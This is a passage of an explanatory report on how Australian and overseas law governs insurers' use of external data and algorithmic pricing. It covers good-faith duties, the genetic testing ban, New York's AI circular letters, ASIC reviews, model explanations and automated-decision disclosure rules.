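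This argument is strongest for plain records. If an applicant claims not to smoke and the insurer holds five years of cigarette receipts, it is reasonable to say that the insurer had the information. A model's estimate that the applicant has a 70 per cent chance of being a smoker is weaker support, since three in ten such applicants do not smoke. If smoking only affects some of the 200 unlabelled numbers in a customer profile, nobody at the insurer knows that the applicant smokes, although the premium may already reflect it. In 2021 the new rules were untested on this point.

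### The right to written reasons

Section 75 of the Insurance Contracts Act lets customers ask for written reasons if an insurer rejects them, cancels their policy, does not offer renewal or offers worse terms than it otherwise would. The industry's code of practice also gives them a right to the information the insurer relied on, unless the insurer has reasonable grounds to refuse.

Customers have to know about these rights and request an explanation. Bednarz and Manwaring found no guidance on how much detail the insurer must then give. Neither section 75 nor the code requires the insurer to use plain language or give the actuarial basis for its decision. Some limit is understandable, because full disclosure would be expensive and could reveal trade secrets. But a reply such as "our risk assessment" would not help a customer find a mistake.

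Personalised pricing creates a further problem for section 75. The right to reasons for a high price depends on a comparison with the terms the insurer would otherwise offer. If every customer gets an individual price, it is unclear what those terms are.

### Utmost good faith and *Kelly*

Section 13 of the Act puts a duty of utmost good faith into every insurance contract, binding both the insurer and the customer. In *Carter v Boehm*, Lord Mansfield gave the example of an insurer who covers a ship's voyage while privately knowing that the ship has arrived, and who must return the premium. Modern courts have described the duty as one of commercial decency and fairness, with due regard to the customer's interests. An insurer can breach it by acting capriciously or unreasonably, even if it is honest, but it does not have to put the customer's interests before its own.

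Bednarz and Manwaring argue from this duty that insurers who use data to price a risk should also be accountable for that data when a customer makes a claim. They credit the idea of this quid pro quo to an anonymous reviewer. At a minimum, they say, insurers should tell customers what they have discovered and how it might affect a claim.

The main obstacle is *Kelly v New Zealand Insurance* (1996). Kelly's insurer had a loss adjuster's report that mentioned several expensive items in his house. The insurer accepted a higher premium without explaining what would happen if he failed to provide a list of his valuables. The court found no breach of good faith, because only Kelly knew exactly what he owned and what it was worth. He had also refused to provide a list, possibly because he was worried about the tax authorities.

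Bednarz and Manwaring accept that *Kelly* is against them, but argue that new technology justifies a higher standard. A court could also distinguish the case on its facts. Kelly knew that his insurer wanted a list and chose not to give one, whereas a customer may not know that an insurer holds extrinsic data. If the insurer has a jeweller's record of a $15,000 ring, it knows about a specific item and its price, and could easily warn the customer that the policy does not cover it. The argument is weaker for inferences, because a model's prediction that a household probably owns jewellery is vaguer than the report in *Kelly*, which named actual items and was still too vague.

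The duty of good faith may also restrict which models insurers use. Bednarz and Manwaring argue that an insurer could breach it by knowingly using an unexplainable model and making no effort to control bias. But the duty probably does not prevent insurers from using accurate data to set prices. In their stylised market, Bednarz and colleagues saw no obvious ground for calling the insurers dishonest or unfair, provided that the data was reliable and fair to use and the insurers did not mislead anyone. The separate duty to provide financial services efficiently, honestly and fairly also concerns an insurer's processes more than its prices. The blunt conclusion of 2022 therefore holds up fairly well on pricing.

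The remedies are also uneven. A customer with a policy can sue for damages, but someone the insurer turned away has no contract that the insurer could have breached. Bednarz and Manwaring also doubt that customers without lawyers could argue such an uncertain duty successfully before the financial complaints authority. ASIC has stronger powers. It can sue on behalf of customers, and since 2019 a breach of the duty can lead to a civil penalty. Insurers must also report their own significant breaches. The case against TAL showed that courts enforce the duty when an insurer mishandles a claim.

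### A comparison with the United Kingdom

Soyer (2022), in *Use of Big Data Analytics and Sensor Technology in Consumer Insurance Context*, reached a similar conclusion about risk assessment in the United Kingdom, where the rules on data are stricter. Insurers there need explicit consent to process especially sensitive data, and people have a right not to be subject to certain fully automated decisions. But insurers can obtain this consent through carefully worded privacy notices, and customers may not understand what they are agreeing to. The law also sets no limit on how far back an insurer can look, so an embarrassing post from years ago could count against an applicant. This suggests that stricter consent rules alone would do little to protect Australians.

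Soyer is more sceptical than Bednarz and Manwaring about good faith. English law has traditionally used the doctrine to protect the party who knows less, and Soyer doubts that this is the consumer, who generated the data. That doubt is hard to accept for extrinsic data, because drivers may know what they bought at the supermarket but not that an insurer has the list or what the list predicts. Soyer's stronger objection is that an insurer cannot disclose how a model weighs personal data if even its programmers cannot explain it. Soyer therefore favours guidelines from the regulator and random audits of insurers' algorithms.

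Soyer is less worried about policies that use tracking devices to enforce their terms, such as a ban on driving at certain hours. If the term is clear, customers know what the insurer is monitoring and can usually comply, so Soyer considers existing consumer and insurance law adequate.

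## Which remedies do the authors put forward, and what has been tried?

The University of Sydney release lists four options from Bednarz and Manwaring's 2022 research, some of which other countries had already explored:

1. Ban insurers from using external data.
2. Allow insurers to use only certain factors.
3. Require transparency, including explanations of the models.
4. Tighten privacy law, with stricter rules for privacy notices, so that firms may collect, use and disclose personal information only as consumers can reasonably expect.

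The release does not rank the options or discuss their costs.

### The case for acting early

Bednarz and Manwaring want policymakers to act before insurers invest in software and strategies built on big data, because insurers that have already invested will resist regulation. For example, an insurer that had spent $20 million on a pricing system fed by shopping records would have a much stronger reason to oppose a ban on using those records than one still considering the purchase.

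In 2021 Bednarz and Manwaring were more cautious, writing that legal change should respond to evidence that the risks are real and existing rules are inadequate. They also cited research suggesting that restrictive regulation can hold back financial firms' use of AI. The two positions are hard to combine because good evidence of harm tends to emerge only after firms have adopted a technology, and insurers' secrecy delays it further. One compromise is to start with disclosure rules, which are less burdensome than a ban and would produce some of the missing evidence, though insurers could keep investing in the meantime.

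### Banning a type of data

A ban on external data would address discrimination and exclusion most directly, because insurers could no longer charge or reject people based on their shopping. But a ban on everything from outside the application form would deprive home insurers of flood maps and car insurers of official driving records, making prices less accurate. It also would not stop insurers from using their own records in surprising ways.

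Australia has since restricted insurers' use of a much narrower type of data. The Australian Parliament's *Treasury Laws Amendment (Genetic Testing Protections in Life Insurance and Other Measures)* (2026) stops life insurers from using genetic test results against customers in decisions made from 8 October 2026. It does not apply to other kinds of insurance. The Australian Treasury's *Legislation passed to ban the use of adverse genetic testing results* (2026) explains that fear of losing cover should not discourage people from taking tests that can save their lives.

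The ban covers genetic test results and whether a person or a blood relative has had a test, plans to have one or has been advised to have one. It does not cover a diagnosed disease, even if a genetic test contributed to the diagnosis. For example, a life insurer may not penalise a healthy applicant for carrying a gene variant linked to breast cancer, but it may take breast cancer into account once a doctor has diagnosed it.

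An insurer that uses protected information breaks the law even if the information made no difference to its decision. It also must not ask for test results or offer a discount in return for them. Parliament also amended the Disability Discrimination Act so that life insurers can no longer defend this kind of discrimination as reasonable, however good their actuarial data is.

Customers may still volunteer a result, and the insurer may use it with their written consent if this does not disadvantage them. The exception helps people who have a family history of an inherited disease but have tested negative. It could also recreate the pressure to share that Bednarz and colleagues described for bank data, because insurers may still ask which diseases doctors have diagnosed in an applicant's relatives. Suppose 100 applicants each have a parent with a disease that half of them have inherited, and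 those who have inherited it cost the insurer $1,000 a year more. Without test results, the insurer adds $500 to every premium. If 30 of the 50 unaffected applicants volunteer their results and avoid the surcharge, the average extra cost of the other 70 rises to $714:

(50 × $1,000) ÷ 70 ≈ $714

The 20 unaffected applicants who stayed silent would pay more, even though the insurer would not have used anyone's own result against them. The Act requires a review every five years, which must look for unintended consequences like this.

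Such a ban would be harder to write for extrinsic data. A genetic test is a distinct event that a statute can define, whereas a shopping history can reveal almost anything. Clyde & Co's *The Prohibition on Adverse Genetic Testing in Life Insurance* (2026) warns that life insurers must remove direct and indirect reliance on test results from their pricing assumptions and risk models, including results embedded in automated tools and old systems. An insurer with a profile of 200 unlabelled numbers would not know which part to delete. This supports the argument for acting before insurers build such profiles into their systems.

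### Listing the permitted factors

Under the second option, insurers could use only the factors listed in the law, such as age, claims history, type of car and annual distance driven. Legislators would not have to anticipate every new source of data, and customers could find out what affects their premiums.

The earlier example of an insurer with 1,000 customers shows how a list reduces proxy discrimination. When the insurer's model used purchases of a pharmacy product, customers with a disability paid about $426 on average and the others about $408. If neither the product nor the disability is on the list, everyone pays $410, which is about $2 more on average for the 900 customers without the disability.

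The drawback is greater when the prohibited data predicts claims well. For instance, a careful young driver with a short claims history might lose the chance to earn a discount with a tracking device. Someone would also have to update the list as cars and risks change.

A list of permitted factors can fail if it doesn't specify where insurers may get the data. An insurer allowed to use annual distance driven could estimate it from the movements of a customer's phone instead of asking the customer. A listed factor such as postcode can also be a proxy for race.

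### Transparency rules in New York

Transparency rules let insurers keep using extrinsic data but require them to explain how they use it. These rules address opacity directly and can reduce discrimination by helping customers and regulators notice it.

New York's financial regulator introduced such rules for life insurers in January 2019, after investigating how they assessed applicants. According to Mayer Brown's *An Unconventional Circular Letter* (2019), the regulator found insurers using data on home ownership, credit, education and court records. It also found models designed to predict health from retail purchases, social media use and a person's appearance in photographs.

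Under the regulator's circular letter, a life insurer that uses external data needs actuarial support or relevant experience to justify it, and a valid explanation of how and why the data predicts mortality. If it rejects an applicant or charges more, it must give specific reasons and identify the source of the information. It cannot withhold details because an outside firm's algorithm is a trade secret. These rules address the secrecy of algorithms but not their complexity. Mayer Brown expected the checks to take significant time and money, and thought some companies might leave New York rather than reveal their methods.

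In July 2024 the regulator extended its rules to other kinds of insurance and to AI systems that do not use external data. As Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues (2024), in *NYDFS Adopts Circular Letter on the Use of AI in Insurance*, explain, customers who receive an adverse decision must now also learn whether the insurer used AI or bought data from outside, and that they may request the specific data behind the decision. Insurers must test for discrimination before they start using a system and regularly afterwards:

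1. The insurer checks whether the data or model has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group. If it finds none, the test ends.
2. If it finds one, it looks for a legitimate and lawful reason. If there is none, it must change the system and start again.
3. If there is a legitimate reason, it searches for a less discriminatory method that would still meet its business needs. If it finds one, it should switch and retest. Otherwise it repeats the search at least once a year.

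The test covers only groups whose members the insurer can identify or reasonably infer, and the regulator does not expect insurers to collect more data for it. Debevoise's *NYDFS Adopts Final Circular on Use of AI or External Data* (2024) concludes that this arguably limits testing to race and perhaps sex, which insurers can estimate from names and addresses. In the pharmacy example, an insurer that had deleted the disability field might never discover the price gap.

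The 2024 letter is guidance on existing law, although courts have given some weight to the regulator's interpretations. Insurance Journal's *New York Regulator Wants to Know How AI Is Being Used* reported on 7 December 2026 that the regulator had also requested information about AI agents that deal with consumers. The request may shape future policy but does not change the rules on external data.

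### What Australian insurers explain

Australian customers can request written reasons for some decisions under section 75 of the Insurance Contracts Act, but two recent reviews suggest that insurers explain very little unless asked. ASIC's *Road testing transparency in car insurance premiums* (2026) examined documents sent to 320 consumers by five insurers, whose eight brands together hold about 72 per cent of the market. None of the insurers' quotes or renewal notices explained the key factors behind the premium. When a premium changed, two brands gave no reason in the renewal notice and the other six gave only generic reasons.

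Most insurers supplied a separate guide to their pricing. One wrote in its guide that its list of pricing factors was not exhaustive, that it collected information "from you and other sources", and that it could add or remove factors "as we see fit". Customers who read the guide would learn that outside data might affect their premium, but not what the data was.

ASIC also commissioned a survey of more than 2,000 consumers. Of those who contacted their insurer at renewal to query or negotiate the premium, 31 per cent got a lower price without changing their cover. Their original premiums therefore did not depend on risk alone, so an explanation that lists only risk factors would be incomplete.

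The other review came from the General Insurance Code Governance Committee, which monitors the industry's code of practice. In *Applying for motor vehicle insurance*, the committee says it studied online applications for 58 brands of car insurance from 13 insurers, and that some of the insurers could not show how certain questions were relevant to their decisions. Libatique, in *Committee urges motor insurers to clarify online data collection*, reports that only six of the 13 asked only clearly relevant questions. Some used employment as a proxy for how often a person drives, although they had already asked about annual distance. At least one insurer added a flat surcharge solely because of the applicant's previous insurer.

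Four insurers combined answers on topics such as relationships, employment and other vehicles into a lifestyle profile of each customer, which they used to predict claims. Insurance News' *Too much information* quotes the committee's response that the insurers must still tell customers what information they relied on and how it affected the premium. Some insurers would need new systems or procedures to do this, because their existing ones made individual explanations difficult to produce.

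ASIC examined what insurers tell customers, and the committee examined the questions applicants see on screen. Neither review measured insurers' use of extrinsic data. But insurers that cannot explain why they openly ask applicants for information are unlikely to be better at explaining why they use data obtained elsewhere.

The committee planned to check insurers' progress and consider enforcement if it was inadequate. But its powers may shrink under a new draft of the code, which the industry put out for consultation in 2026. The Financial Rights Legal Centre's *Consultation on a Redrafted General Insurance Code of Practice*, a submission on behalf of consumer groups, objects that the draft would limit the committee to serious and systemic breaches. The groups welcome a plan to make the code enforceable as part of each customer's contract.

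### What an explanation could tell a customer

An insurer could explain a machine-learning model's result with feature scores, which divide a prediction among the facts that went into it. A common type, the Shapley value, is the average change in the prediction when a fact is added, taken over every order in which the facts could be added. Debevoise mentions these scores as one way for New York insurers to find out which variables cause differences between groups. An insurer could also show the scores to customers.

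Suppose the average premium is $600, and an insurer quotes $800 to a driver who covers long distances and often drives at night. With the long distances alone, the model would have predicted $700. With the night driving alone, it would have predicted $640. The scores average two calculations:

| Order | Added by distance | Added by night driving |
|---|---|---|
| Distance first | $100 | $100 |
| Night driving first | $160 | $40 |
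| **Average (the score)** | **$130** | **$70** |

The scores add up to the $200 difference from the average premium. But the driver might wrongly conclude that reducing her distance to the average would save $130. It would save $160, because the model's premium for night driving alone is $640.

A counterfactual explanation gives her that figure: "if you had driven an average distance, your premium would have been $640". She can act on this more easily, and the insurer does not have to reveal the rest of the model. However, the insurer can choose which counterfactual to give, so it could mention distance to a customer and leave out a pharmacy purchase that also raised the price. Some counterfactuals are useless, such as "if you had been ten years older". And if the insurer changes its model, the driver may cut her distance and still not get the lower price.

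Neither method shows whether a factor causes claims or whether the data behind it is correct. The parent who buys energy drinks for a teenager first needs to know that the insurer has the purchase record and where it came from. New York's right to request the specific data is more useful for this than a score. Explanations also have a drawback for insurers, since a driver who learns that energy drinks raise premiums can hide the purchases by paying in cash, without driving any better.

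### Privacy law and reasonable expectations

The fourth option would stop extrinsic data from reaching the insurer. A supermarket could pass on its shopping records only if customers would reasonably expect it to. Drivers who accept a tracking device for a discount could still share their data, because they expect the insurer to use it.

The Privacy Act already restricts unexpected uses of personal data, but firms can get around this by obtaining consent. A stricter rule would therefore achieve little unless it applied even when customers had agreed to the terms. It could also block some useful practices that customers do not expect, such as certain fraud checks, and it would protect people less as they came to expect more uses of their data.

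Parliament has so far taken a smaller step. The Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2024 created a duty to disclose automated decisions, which starts on 10 December 2026, according to the *ADM Issues Paper* (2026) from the privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC). According to Gilbert + Tobin's *Automated decision making transparency under the Privacy Act*, the duty applies when an organisation uses personal information in a computer program that makes, or substantially and directly contributes to, a decision that significantly affects someone. It covers decisions made after the start date even if the organisation collected the data earlier.

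The decisions covered by the duty include those that affect a person's contractual rights or access to a significant service, according to Allens' *Automated decision making transparency* (2026). Refusing to insure someone probably qualifies, but it is less clear whether charging a higher premium does. An insurer cannot avoid the duty just by having an employee approve the model's recommendation.

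The new duty gives customers much less information than the New York rules. Hamilton Locke's *Transparency in automated decision-making* lists what organisations must disclose, and Thomsons' *Opening the black box* notes that a high-level description is enough.

| | New York circular letter, 2024 | Australian duty, from 10 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the information appears | In a notice to the customer | In the privacy policy |
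| What it describes | The reasons for one adverse decision | The kinds of decisions that programs make or contribute to |
| What it reveals about the data | The specific source | The kinds of personal information used |

Few people read privacy policies, so the disclosures may help regulators and journalists more than customers. The duty may also not cover de-identified data. The insurer in the earlier example, which charges 30-year-olds in one postcode more because of anonymous shopping records, might disclose only that it uses age and address, since these are the only personal information its program takes from the applicant.

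A broader reform would require firms to handle personal information in a way that is fair and reasonable in the circumstances, whether or not the person has consented. The Attorney-General's Department proposed this test in 2023, with people's reasonable expectations as one factor, and the government agreed in principle that year, but the 2024 Act did not include it. MinterEllison's *OAIC seeks feedback on automated decision making* describes that Act as the first tranche of reform, and Corrs' *Automated decision-making* describes broader reforms as "on the horizon".
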